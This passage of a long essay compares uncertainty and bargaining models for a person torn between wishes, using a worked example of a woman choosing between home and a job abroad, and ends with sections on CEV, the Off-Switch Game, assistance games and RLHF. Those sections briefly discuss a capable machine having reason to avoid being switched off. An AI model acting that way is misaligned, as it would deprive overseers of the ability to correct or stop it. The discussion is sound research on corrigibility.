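If her credences are close to even, a small change in them can reverse the expected-value recommendation. At 51% for deworming, all the money goes there, and at 49%, all of it goes to soup kitchens. The Nash solution, with each theory's worst option as the fallback, only changes the split from 51:49 to 49:51. This objection to expected value is less serious than it seems, because expected value also implies that the choice matters little near the midpoint.

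The Nash solution supports splitting, but it has the drawback, noted earlier, of rating a weighted coin toss for the whole sum just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that expected value handles James better. On their view, either the value of the causes doesn't rise linearly with the money given, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one cause, however appealing it seems.

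Their first possibility would also remove the problem with the coin toss. Suppose the woman is dividing ten years between home and abroad, and the first years at home matter more to the wish to stay than later ones. Say that spending a share x of the ten years at home is worth 10 × √x to the wish to stay and 10 × (1 − x) to the wish to go. Six years at home are then worth 7.7 to the wish to stay, while a 60% chance of all ten is worth only 6. Both options are worth 4 to the wish to go, so the split is now better than the lottery.

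With diminishing returns, the exact proportions no longer hold, as Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* shows for donations. For the woman, the Nash solution with a fallback of zero gives 4.3 years at home. Maximizing expected value on equal scales also divides her time, but gives 5.6 years at home. Diminishing returns therefore remove the awkward coin toss, but they also let a helper justify splitting the time without the bargaining model.

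Kaczmarek and colleagues' version of bargaining, in which each theory owns a share of the money, can favour the split even when values are linear. A coin toss with the same expected scores is no better for either theory than spending its own share, so they make no deal and each spends its share. The preference for splitting then comes from ownership, not from the Nash formula. Ownership is a reasonable basis for dividing the woman's time if both wishes have a claim to it, but it gives James no reason to split if he only wants to do the most good.

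Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider another defence, that if many donors each tossed a coin, the money would be divided anyway. They reject it because it uses an answer to one person's uncertainty to solve a coordination problem among many people. Something similar could work for one person who makes many small choices. A single draw would send the woman abroad for all ten years or none. If she instead drew lots every year, with a 40% chance of going abroad each time, she would have about a 90% chance of spending between two and six of the ten years abroad.

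The wish to split might also be a bias. Lloyd describes investors who divide their savings evenly among whatever funds they are offered, so they put four fifths into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four fifths into stocks when the numbers are reversed. Lloyd replies that his intuition in favour of splitting between moral theories holds up much better on reflection than any intuition he has about splitting under factual uncertainty. He is also unsure whether it is wrong to treat the lottery and the split as equally good.

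The coin toss shows that the Nash solution doesn't explain why people prefer to split. The bargaining model can still guide action, because the helper can let the woman choose among equally good solutions, and she will probably choose the one without a gamble. If she does, her dislike of gambling has decided the choice, and the helper should say so.

### Would the parts want an answer?

Plant worries that bargaining can't explain why learning more about one's values is worthwhile. In his example, a philanthropist has 40% credence that one cause is the priority and 60% that another is, and suspects that further study would leave her at 50% for each. The first cause's representative can only gain from this and the second's can only lose, so they would disagree about whether she should study. The example is slightly strange, because someone who expects study to raise her credence in a view should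 already have raised it.

The post-abroad case shows the problem without this flaw. Suppose an infallible oracle offers to name the true wish, asking for nothing in return, and the wish it names will get its way completely. Under the part-year arrangement, each part has a score of 7. If the parts judge the offer by the credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected score is 6 for the wish to stay and 4 for the wish to go. Both are below 7, so the parts would turn down the offer, even though the answer is worth 3 points under the uncertainty model.

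A defender could argue that both parts would accept if the oracle were infallible, but the argument doesn't work for fallible answers. It holds that each part represents a single view, so each should be certain that the oracle will name it and expect 10 instead of 7. Suppose instead that her answer is 80% reliable and that the weights follow the credences. If she says "stay", the new Nash solution gives 8.6 to the wish to stay and 3.3 to the wish to go. If she says "go", it gives them 6.4 and 7.3. A part that is sure of being the true one expects her to name it 80% of the time. The wish to stay therefore expects 8.1, but the wish to go expects only 6.5, less than the 7 it already has. The wish to go would veto the question, although the uncertainty model recommends asking it.

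Plant suggests adding some undecided representatives, who would value the information because they have yet to form a view. This would probably work, but only because it reintroduces the uncertainty model within the bargaining model. He also passes on Patrick Kaczmarek's idea that representatives would look for non-moral information likely to win the others over. That gives them a reason to do research, though its purpose is to persuade.

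This is a strong objection to using bargaining for a person who is unsure. If the woman is instead divided, neither of her wishes is false, so the oracle has nothing to report. A helper still has questions to ask her and can estimate how much each answer would matter.

- **What would happen without a deal?** If the helper assumes a fallback of zero when she would in fact drift, or the reverse, the Nash product ends up about 8% below its best value. That is equivalent to an 8% cut in both parts' gains.
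- **How much influence should each wish have?** With the drifting fallback, getting the weight wrong by 0.1 lowers the product by about 2%, and getting it wrong by 0.2 lowers it by about 8%.
- **What terms could she accept?** With a fallback of zero, finding an arrangement worth 8 to each wish instead of 7 would raise the product by 14%.

Given these numbers, the helper should spend more time looking for better terms than measuring the weights, and should find out what would happen without a deal before deciding between weights of 0.5 and 0.6.

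### A faint wish with enormous stakes

The models also differ when an unlikely hypothesis implies huge stakes. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets such a hypothesis determine the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. She then reads that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, roughly a billion times the number of humans. Their numbers more than make up for her low credence, so she gives nearly all her time and money to a project that she thinks is almost certainly worthless.

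The woman could face a smaller version of this. Suppose that at seventeen she promised her dying mother never to live outside the valley. She now thinks there is only a 1% chance that keeping the promise is what she truly wants, but if it is, breaking it would be a thousand times as bad for her as anything else at stake. Under the uncertainty model, she should never leave, because stakes of a thousand to one outweigh odds of 99 to one.

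In the bargaining model, the size of the claim makes no difference. If the only options are keeping the promise and breaking it, and failing to agree is as bad for each part as its worse option, a weight of 1% gives the promise a 1% chance of being kept. The chance would still be 1% if the stakes were a million times as great.

The Nash solution can still give in, for a different reason. Let a₁ be the option that the strong part prefers and a₂ the one that the faint part prefers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the solution is a₂ outright if

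w₂/w₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) ÷ (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) ÷ (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))].

The first bracket is what the strong part loses by giving in, divided by how much worse a breakdown would be for it than giving in. The second bracket equals 1 if a breakdown is exactly as bad for the faint part as losing. Multiplying all the faint part's scores by a thousand changes nothing, because the thousand cancels out.

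With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the strong part therefore gives in only if it would lose more than 99 times as much from a breakdown as from giving in. If it loses 10 points by giving in, it would have to lose more than a further 990 from a breakdown. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the threshold is only 1.5 times, and the earlier example of a lasting quarrel with her father just reaches it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases of fanaticism meet the condition, since that depends on the choice of fallback. In the woman's case, a helper can check by asking what would really happen if she never decided.

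Bargaining also can't help if the long shot lies inside one part. Whether insects can suffer looks like a question of fact, so a single moral view that counts all suffering equally would multiply the small chance that they can by the huge number of insects and reach Heiyau's conclusion without any bargaining. If the wish to stay gives going a very low score because of a remote chance that her father will die alone, the score in the table already reflects that chance, and neither model will remove it.

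Plant thinks fanaticism is worse when the uncertainty is about values. He considers two alternatives to saving one life for certain. The first is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. The second is a guaranteed conversion to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true and values the conversion as highly as saving a billion lives. Each has a thousand times the expected value of saving the one life. Plant finds it reasonable to choose the first but a mistake to choose the second, because the conversion very likely has no value. The contrast is less clear than he suggests, since he also says that most people find fanaticism troubling for ordinary risks, and many of them would presumably save the one life in both cases.

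Resisting fanaticism also has a drawback. Someone may be nearly certain that only consequences matter, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a lingering doubt may still make it right for them to refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good. Similarly, if the woman has a 5% suspicion that she would be giving up what matters most to her, she may be right to take it much more seriously than a weight of 5% allows.

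A view can also determine a decision because the other view permits what it requires. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car and could save a child's life with the money instead. Common-sense morality permits either, but a demanding view in which he has a little credence requires him to give. Expected value favors giving everything, since both views permit it. Kaczmarek and colleagues say he may also give only the demanding view's share and keep the rest for the car.

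The Nash product doesn't establish this, because the common-sense view gains nothing from any deal, which makes the product zero for every option. Nash also requires that no other option be better for one party and as good for the rest. That condition would favour giving everything, so the permission to keep the money again has to come from ownership. The problem is smaller when the parties are George's wishes, because his desire for the car then has a weight of its own.

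### Choosing the wrong model

Suppose the woman is divided and the helper treats her as unsure. If the helper presses her to say which wish is the true one, she will probably give an answer. If she says "stay", the helper drops the part-year arrangement. The score for her wish to stay rises from 7 to 10, and the score for her wish to go falls from 7 to 0, which is no better than having no deal. When she later misses the work she gave up, the helper may conclude that the guess was wrong and ask again. If she then says "go", the helper may advise her to leave, and she could go back and forth for years even though neither wish is a mistake.

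If she is unsure but the helper treats her as divided, in the basic case she gets an expected value of 7 instead of the 8 that an 80% reliable answer would have given her. The loss is greater when the stakes are unequal. If staying counts four times as much, the part-year arrangement is worth 19.6, while staying is worth 24. If no compromise is available, a 60:40 draw is worth 16. The helper may also stop looking for evidence and treat a friend's remark that could have settled the matter as an argument for one side.

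In the basic case, treating her as divided is safer because the part-year arrangement lets her keep both the post and time with her father, whereas dropping one wish may mean losing the post permanently. When one loss would be far worse than the other, treating her as divided becomes the more dangerous mistake, unless the helper has accounted for the difference in the weights.

It is probably better for a helper to compare the two mistakes directly, as above, than to give each model a credence and average their recommendations. Plant notes that anyone unsure about morality should presumably also be unsure about how to handle that uncertainty, which could lead to an endless regress. Averaging would also require a scale for comparing points of expected value with percentages of a Nash product.

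### When she is both unsure and divided

The woman may endorse both wishes without knowing how much influence each should have. Suppose the drifting fallback applies, and a weight of 0.5 for the wish to stay seems as likely as 0.7. In the logarithmic form of the Nash solution, each option's total is linear in the weights, so averaging the totals gives the same result as using the average weight of 0.6, which leads to one third staying. Whichever weight is right, the product is then only about 2% below its best value, so she doesn't have to know which it is first.

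The same shortcut is a bad idea if she is unsure whether one of the wishes is really hers. She may be certain that she wants to be near her father, but suspect that she wants the post only because a colleague dared her to apply. If the suspicion is right, there is nothing to bargain over and she should stay. If it is wrong, the wish to go should get its full weight of 0.4. If the helper thinks the two equally likely and halves the weight to 0.2, then with a fallback of zero the solution becomes one third staying and two thirds part-year, which gives the wish to go too little if it is real and too much if it isn't.

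Here the helper should use the uncertainty model first, because the question has an answer, and then bargain only over the wishes that remain. If the employer won't wait, the part-year arrangement would also help her find out whether she cares about the work, since she would spend a few months in the post.

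## When to hold back from acting

Every method so far ends with the helper recommending something. The helper can also leave the choice open, either to give the woman more time or because nobody else has the standing to choose for her.

A well-known argument for holding back concerns artificial intelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him. His "extrapolated volition" is what he would ask for if he knew better, which is close to what "true values" means in the uncertainty model.

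### Spread and muddle

Yudkowsky describes two ways it can be hard to say what someone would want. He calls one spread, meaning that the answer is unpredictable. For example, a person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too complicated to compute.

The other is muddle, or self-contradiction. The person wouldn't want a banana if she got one tomorrow, but if she didn't get one, she would complain that she had wanted it.

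Spread resembles the uncertainty model because the helper can't tell which wish she would end up with and can assign a credence to each. The match isn't perfect, because if the spread comes from real randomness, the 30% is only a forecast.

Muddle resembles division in that learning more doesn't resolve the conflict. But it is worse than the woman's division, because a compromise could give her much of what she wants from both staying and going. The person with the banana is dissatisfied whatever happens, so no deal would help. A helper can check for muddle by asking about earlier choices. If someone has regretted every job she took and every job she turned down, a better list of options probably won't help her.

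In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. A wish gives it less reason to act if the wish is unpredictable ("spread") or contradictory ("muddle"). A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%.

Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If a young system finds too much spread or muddle, it should leave the problem pending instead of guessing, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

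Two days after writing the essay, he decided that the rules about agreement described a pleasant world to live in, and that the AI's starting design should include them only if they didn't make early mistakes too hard to correct. He didn't say whether this also applied to the instruction not to guess.

The rule that a "no" needs less support than a "yes" is useful to a human helper when one step closes off options and the other doesn't. Even with weak evidence, the helper can reasonably advise the woman not to sell her flat yet. The rule is less useful for her main choice, because "don't leave your father" and "don't let the post go" are both warnings against a loss.

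Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for people than for his imagined AI. In everyday life, he says, a helpful person shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree with after hearing the explanation, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too inclined to interfere for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should go no further. So a helper who thinks the woman would choose her career after a year of reflection can tell her so, but shouldn't accept the post on her behalf unless she agrees.

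### Agreement between people, or within one person?

Readers disagree about what "coherent" refers to in the proposal's name, and the answer matters for someone whose own values conflict. In the 2004 essay, coherence is strong agreement between the extrapolated wishes of many people. On one reading, it is only that, and a single person's contradictions are handled in an earlier step, in which she (or a better-informed version of her) hears what they are and says how she wants to resolve them.

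Yudkowsky later gave a different account, quoted in LessWrong's entry on the idea. He wrote that if such an AI were run on one extrapolated human, it "should only act on the coherent parts". If her reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open rather than decide for her. The essay's approach was already somewhat similar, since a person's wish counts for less when she is muddled about it.

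The first reading works well if the woman has a view about how to resolve her conflict. She might say that she wants whichever choice she would be less ashamed of at sixty, and the helper can work from that. If she has no such view, asking her won't help, and the later remark is more useful. It directs the helper to actions that serve both wishes, which might include finding out what home care her father is entitled to or teaching him to make video calls. The helper can start on these today without taking sides.

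### Keeping every option that could be best

Sometimes the woman has to choose before the conflict is over. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that a person always has a single ranking that already balances all her values. In his view, a rational choice only has to be what he calls "admissible", not necessarily the best.

*Choice and Foreknowledge*, a chapter of Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986), defines an option as admissible if it is best under at least one of the ways of evaluating options that a person's commitments permit. Another chapter, *Value Structures*, counts personal ideals and projects among these commitments, along with moral principles, so the rule can apply to wishes.

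Suppose the scores in the table for the post abroad are on equal scales and the wish to stay may have any weight from 0 to 1. As with credences, going is best if the weight is below 0.3, staying is best if it is above 0.7, and the part-year arrangement is best in between, so all three options are admissible. If the woman is sure that the wish to stay deserves a weight of at least 0.4, going is no longer admissible. If she is also sure that it deserves no more than 0.6, only the part-year arrangement remains.

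When several options pass the first test, Levi allows a second, such as comparing their worst cases. The part-year arrangement wins this comparison because it scores 7 on both wishes, while staying and going each score 0 on one.

The worst-case test depends on how low each wish's scores are. Suppose her father is dying, and the scores for the wish to stay drop to −10 for staying, −13 for the part-year arrangement and −20 for going. The gaps between the options haven't changed, so at any given weight the weighted totals rank them as they did before. But each option's worst score now comes from the wish to stay, so the test selects staying. A helper who uses the test should check that one wish isn't the source of every option's worst score.

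The order of the two tests also matters. A part-year arrangement that scores only 4 on each wish would never have the highest weighted total, so Levi's rule excludes it before applying the worst-case test, which would have chosen it.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, gives the example of two allies in the Iraq War. George wants to continue the war, Tony wants to withdraw immediately, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. If both rate the phased withdrawal less than halfway between their worst and best options, they should rule it out. If both rate it at halfway or above, all three options are permitted.

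When one rating is above halfway and the other below, their sum determines whether a compromise can be best. A part-year arrangement worth 6 to one of the woman's wishes and 3 to the other is never best, because some lottery between staying and going beats it on both. For example, a 65% chance of staying gives the wishes 6.5 and 3.5. A compromise worth 8 and 3 could still be best. The rule relies heavily on lotteries, so if she would never draw lots over her father's last years, the helper should hesitate before ruling out a poor compromise that she could live with.

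A more lenient rule drops an option only if some single rival beats it under every permissible weighting. This rule would keep the compromise worth 4, because staying beats it only at weights above 0.4 and going beats it only at weights below 0.6. Levi considers this rule too weak. Even under his own rule, an excluded option can return. If the employer withdrew the full-year post, the compromise would compete only with staying and would be best at any weight below 0.4. Keeping a note of excluded options is therefore worthwhile.

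Levi argues that giving each permissible weighting a credence and averaging them misunderstands what it is to be undecided between them. If the helper were 50% confident in a weight of 0.4 and 50% confident in 0.8, averaging would produce a single weight of 0.6. He concludes that permissible weightings are neither true nor false, so his rule fits a woman who is divided better than one who is unsure.

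Levi asks people to suspend judgement when their values conflict, but he accepts that they may have to act before they can inquire further. His rule is for choosing while judgement is still suspended.

### When there is no fact about which option is best

J. Robert G. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, offers another account of why a conflict might have no answer. (He isn't the Bernard Williams who compared conflicts of desire with conflicts of belief.) Following a suggestion by John Broome, he argues that when values conflict, it is indeterminate which outcome is best. An option's overall value is

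A × x + (1 − A) × y,

where x and y are its scores on the two values and A is the weight of the first. Extreme weights are definitely wrong, but there is a range in which no particular weight is definitely right.

In his example, someone can give a box of goods to an arts charity or a homelessness charity. The arts charity would produce 20 units of artistic good, and the homelessness charity would produce 25 units of relief from suffering. If A may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the totals range from 8 for the arts charity and 15 for the homelessness charity, when A is 0.4, to 12 and 10, when A is 0.6. Adding a point to the arts charity's total doesn't change which charity has the higher total at either end of the range. This would explain why a slightly higher salary doesn't settle the woman's conflict.

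If the weight of her wish to stay also ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, the part-year arrangement would be best at every weight in that range, and the indeterminacy wouldn't matter. Without that arrangement, staying is best if the weight is above 0.5 and going is best if it is below, so there is no fact about which she should do.

Robert Williams thinks that either choice is then permissible in a weak sense. Neither is definitely wrong, so nobody can criticise the woman without taking a side on a question that has no answer. But her choices have to be consistent with each other. He cites an argument from Ruth Chang that can be adapted to her case. Suppose she turns down the post at a higher salary to stay, and a month later gives up staying for the same post at the original salary. Each choice is permissible on its own, but together they leave her with a worse job than the one she refused. A helper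 can guard against this by asking her to write down why she made the first choice, so that she notices if the second contradicts it.

He also expects her to keep wondering whether she chose correctly. Having chosen, she is committed to thinking she was right. But she knows that someone in her position, with the same information and the same way of deciding, could have chosen differently, and she has to think that person would have been wrong. So she must regard her own way of deciding as unreliable, which tempts her to reopen the question.

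Chang objects that indeterminate cases don't feel like this. Someone who has to sort a borderline-bald man as "bald" or "not bald" can toss a coin and forget about it. Robert Williams replies that the sorting doesn't matter, and that people do agonise when the stakes are high. If he is right, one of the signs for telling the two models apart is weaker than it seemed. "I think I chose wrongly" suggested that a person was unsure, but she might also say it when there was no right answer.

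His proposal also gives a reason to hold back. He imagines that Alpha will step into a machine that scrambles her mind so thoroughly that there is no fact about whether Omega, who steps out, is the same person. Alpha can have a holiday now if either she does hard labour before entering the machine or Omega does it afterwards. She should plainly do it herself, because that option is definitely acceptable, while the other may amount to making a stranger work for her holiday. He concludes that people should prefer a definitely acceptable option when they have one, and avoid taking a stand on an indeterminate question until they have to. He leaves open whether people torn between values behave this way.

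He also thinks that tossing a coin is callous when the stakes are high, and often definitely wrong. If the woman can't have the part-year arrangement, his view counts against the 60:40 draw that the bargaining model recommends. At every weight except 0.5, the draw is worse than taking whichever option is better at that weight.

### A patient who changes his mind

In hospitals, the decision can be whether to go on living. Swindell (2008), in *Respecting Autonomy in Cases of Ambivalence Regarding End of Life Decisions*, describes a patient she met while working in the bioethics department of an American hospital. Mr X was 70 when a head-on collision left him unconscious, on a ventilator and paralysed from the neck down. His wife and adult children agreed that he wouldn't want to live like that, and his advance directive supported them. Then he woke up and, to everyone's surprise, said he wanted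 to stay on the ventilator. The next day he said he wanted to come off it and die. His family, his doctors and the ethicists talked with him for weeks, but he didn't know what he wanted.

Swindell says that such ambivalence is common at the end of life and staff often respond by deciding for the patient. She distinguishes paralysing ambivalence, which prevents a decision, from residual ambivalence, in which a person can decide but still feels the pull of the other side. She argues that only the paralysing kind takes away a patient's autonomy, and that some residual ambivalence is desirable. Doctors therefore don't have to wait for a patient's doubts or sadness to pass before accepting his decision.

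For the paralysing kind of conflict, she wants to help the patient reach his own decision. The responses she considers include giving him more information, examining how his desires fit together and inviting him to make a leap, and changing the circumstances that cause the conflict. She also considers not choosing at all.

For Mr X, not choosing means staying on the ventilator, which satisfies one of his two wishes. There is good reason to accept this for a while, because death is irreversible and he can still come off the ventilator later. But each day on it goes against his other wish. If he stayed torn for years, his wish to live would be fully satisfied without anyone having decided that it should be. Intensive-care doctors sometimes agree to continue treatment for a fixed period and then review it. This keeps the choice open and limits how far the delay favors one wish over the other.

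### What waiting does to each wish

Advising the woman to wait can favor staying, even if her helper sees it as a way to avoid taking sides. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that the employer gives the post to someone else. After ten weeks, the chance that it is still open is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If she waits that long, she has about a 40% chance of losing the post and having to stay.

If she would otherwise take the part-year arrangement, this raises the expected score for the wish to stay from 7 to 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2 and lowers the score for the wish to go from 7 to 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.2. Delay favours the wish to stay because she is at home while she thinks. If she had already moved and was considering coming back, delay would favour the wish to go, and her father would be getting older in the meantime.

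Waiting is neutral if all the options will still be available afterward on the same terms, and if the time spent waiting is worth about the same to both wishes. Suppose the employer agrees to hold the post for three months and asks for nothing in return. She will spend those months at home, which slightly favors the wish to stay. If she is choosing how to spend the next ten years, three months is 2.5% of the time, and she could make up for it with a longer first stay abroad. A year's delay is harder to make up for, especially if her father's health is failing. Her brother's three-day wait before booking a flight home is close to neutral, since there will be other flights.

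A helper who isn't sure whether waiting is neutral can imagine the starting point reversed, so that the person already lives abroad and is deciding whether to come home. If the helper wouldn't tell her to take her time in that case, the original advice to wait amounted to advice to stay home.

Both choices have permanent effects, and the helper should ask what they are before calling either choice reversible. A rule of recommending whichever step she can undo seems to favour going, because she could resign from the post and be home within days, whereas the employer is unlikely to offer it twice. But she can't get back the months she would miss with her father, and he may not be alive when she returns.

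### Paying to keep the choice open

Suppose the employer will hold the post for ten weeks if she gives up a relocation payment, a loss worth half a point to each wish. The table compares this with deciding now and with waiting without the hold. Suppose also that she learns nothing in the ten weeks and then takes the part-year arrangement if the post is still open. The credences or weights are again 0.6 and 0.4, the scales are equal and the fallback is zero.

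| | Worth to wish to stay | Worth to wish to go | Expected value | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the part-year arrangement now | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait ten weeks and risk the post | 8.2 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Pay to have the post held for ten weeks | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

If she learns nothing, deciding now is best under both models. If she delays anyway, paying is slightly worse than taking the risk under the uncertainty model, but taking the risk is worse under the bargaining model because nearly all the harm falls on one wish.

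The ten weeks could be worth paying for if she uses them to find something out. If she is unsure and can name her true wish with 80% reliability by the end, the expected value is 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 if she pays and 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 if she takes the risk. Both are better than deciding now. If she is divided, she has no true wish to name, but she might find better terms in that time. The payment would be justified if she had a better than even chance of finding an arrangement worth 8 to each wish instead of 7.

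Often she can keep an option open without delaying the decision. She could let her flat instead of selling it, ask her present employer for a year's leave instead of resigning, or ask for a break clause in the new contract. Each has a drawback she can work out in advance, such as rent, lost seniority or a lower salary. The helper can then ask whether being able to change her mind is worth that much to her. If she is certain she would never use the break clause, she shouldn't accept a lower salary to get it.

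Any delay also needs an end date and a rule for what happens then. Without them she is drifting, which scored 5 for the wish to stay and 0 for the wish to go. She and the helper might agree that if she is still torn on the first of March, she will take the part-year arrangement for one year and keep the flat.

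## Building either model into an AI system

An AI system that acts for people needs a model of what they want, and its designers usually choose one long before anyone with conflicting values uses the system. Most existing methods start from the uncertainty model, which treats a user's wavering answers as noisy reports of a single set of preferences.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a machine and a human share a goal that only the human knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the original definition. The human's preferences are a fixed parameter, θ, which the human can observe. The machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ. Both get the same reward, so the human benefits from teaching and the machine benefits from learning. For the woman in the post-abroad case, θ would be her true values, and the game adds the assumption that she already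 knows them.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small game of this kind to show why a machine might let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a yes or no. Acting is worth U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. If she blocks an action exactly when U is negative, the advantage of waiting over the machine's next best option is

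Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)}.

Suppose an assistant could sign the part-year contract on the woman's behalf. If it doesn't sign, she stays at home. On equal scales, signing gains her 7 points if she truly wants to go and loses her 3 if she truly wants to stay. The table shows the value of signing and of waiting, first if her yes or no is always right and then if it is right 80% of the time.

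| Credence that she truly wants to stay | Sign at once | Wait, if she is always right | Wait, if she is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Waiting is better by 1.8 points when the credence is 0.6 and answers are perfect. This advantage shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain, and disappears at a credence of 0. As with the value of asking, this is because an answer is useful only if it might change the action.

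If she sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant stops waiting before it is certain. At 80% reliability, it does best to wait only while its credence is between about 37% and 90%. Below that range it signs without asking, and above it it leaves her at home without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine that is certain of someone's preferences does best to defer only if she never errs. They don't think deferring is always right, either. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. (In their own formula for human error, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The flat 80% keeps the calculation simple.)

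Critics add that a capable machine could foresee that its uncertainty about a woman's values will end. If it expects to learn them by watching her, it has a reason to avoid being switched off from the start, because that would prevent it from acting on them later. Defenders reply that a machine that had learned her values would serve her well. That reply is much weaker if she is divided, because the machine can become certain of something false about her.

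### When the answers come from two wishes

Suppose the assistant asks her 20 times over several months what she wants. She sometimes expresses one wish and sometimes the other, saying "stay" 12 times and "go" 8 times. If the assistant assumes that she has one true wish and that her answers are independent and 80% reliable, each "stay" multiplies the odds by four and each "go" divides them by four. If it starts out 60% sure that she truly wants to stay, it ends up 99.7% sure. It then leaves her at home and stops asking, although neither wish was a mistake.

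A more careful assistant would notice that her answers don't fit its model. If she truly wanted to stay and her answers were 80% reliable, she would say "stay" 12 times or fewer only about 3% of the time. But if the assistant treats her as unreliable rather than divided, and lowers its estimate of her reliability to 60%, it still reaches a credence of 88% that she wants to stay. At that reliability, it does best to wait only when its credence is between about 61% and 78%, so it stops asking anyway.

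In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose at random and reverse herself the next time, so she will look less than fully rational to a machine. They also prove that a machine stays under the supervision of an imperfectly rational human only if it models its own uncertainty about what she wants. As a remedy, they drop the assumption that she can rank every pair of options.

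A designer could also give the assistant a third hypothesis, that she is divided and equally likely to give either answer. Suppose it starts with 50% on this hypothesis, 30% on a true wish to stay and 20% on a true wish to go. If people who are unsure give the answer that matches their true wish 80% of the time, the same 20 answers raise the probability that she is divided to 90%. If they do so only 60% of the time, it stays at about 50%. The assistant therefore can't rely on counting answers alone, and would also have to ask whether she'd be glad to lose either wish.

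Later research on assistance games has mostly relaxed other assumptions:

- Earlier studies had around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰. Such a large set could include "some time with her father and some time abroad", but the method still looks for one goal.
- *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round. This could represent a woman who wants to go on Monday and stay on Sunday. However, the sequence is fixed before the game starts, so nothing the assistant does can affect what she comes to want.
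- *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the machine's uncertainty. A standing division between wishes has no such step.

The nearest existing template for the bargaining model was designed for groups. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) describe a machine that acts for several people whose payoffs may differ widely. A designer could replace the people with the woman's wishes. But in the version they study most closely, the machine maximises the sum of the payoffs, which with equal weights would mean adding up the points in the post-abroad table. They also warn that people may mislead the machine to get a better result. A designer who represented each wish separately would have to watch for something similar, such as the woman exaggerating how badly she wants the post because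 she expects the machine to favour her other wish.

### Learning from comparisons

Chatbots learn about preferences in a different way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. They use the answers to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The usual formula says that a person chooses a over b with probability

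e^u(a) ÷ (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score. If she chooses each about half the time, the formula gives them nearly equal scores. It would therefore read a woman who says "stay" 60% of the time as mildly preferring to stay, even if each wish cares enormously about the difference.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what this training does when the answers depend on "hidden context", meaning information the reward model isn't given. This could be who gave the answer, which instructions they followed, or the day of the week. For the woman, it could be which of her wishes was strongest when she answered.

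They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, the scores put the options in the same order as a Borda count, the points system used earlier for a vote among the wishes. Here, an option's count is the average probability that someone chooses it over an option drawn at random from the full list, counting a comparison with itself as one half:

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum, over all n options b, of the probability that someone chooses a over b.

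If the wish to stay gives 60% of the woman's answers and the wish to go gives 40%, the counts are as follows.

| Option | Against staying | Against part-year | Against going | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Part of each year | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Go | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

So the trained system ranks staying first, whereas expected value on equal scales and the Nash solution with a fallback of zero both favour the part-year arrangement. Its builders have in effect held a vote between her wishes, though they may think they have used the uncertainty model. As in the earlier vote, adding the two foreign cities she would never accept would put going first.

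Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons, however many it has, can always recover the order of expected values. In the post-abroad case, if the part-year arrangement were worth 1 to each wish instead of 7, the order of expected values would change, but she would answer every comparison in the same way. The problem disappears if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option independently, but two opposed wishes don't do that.

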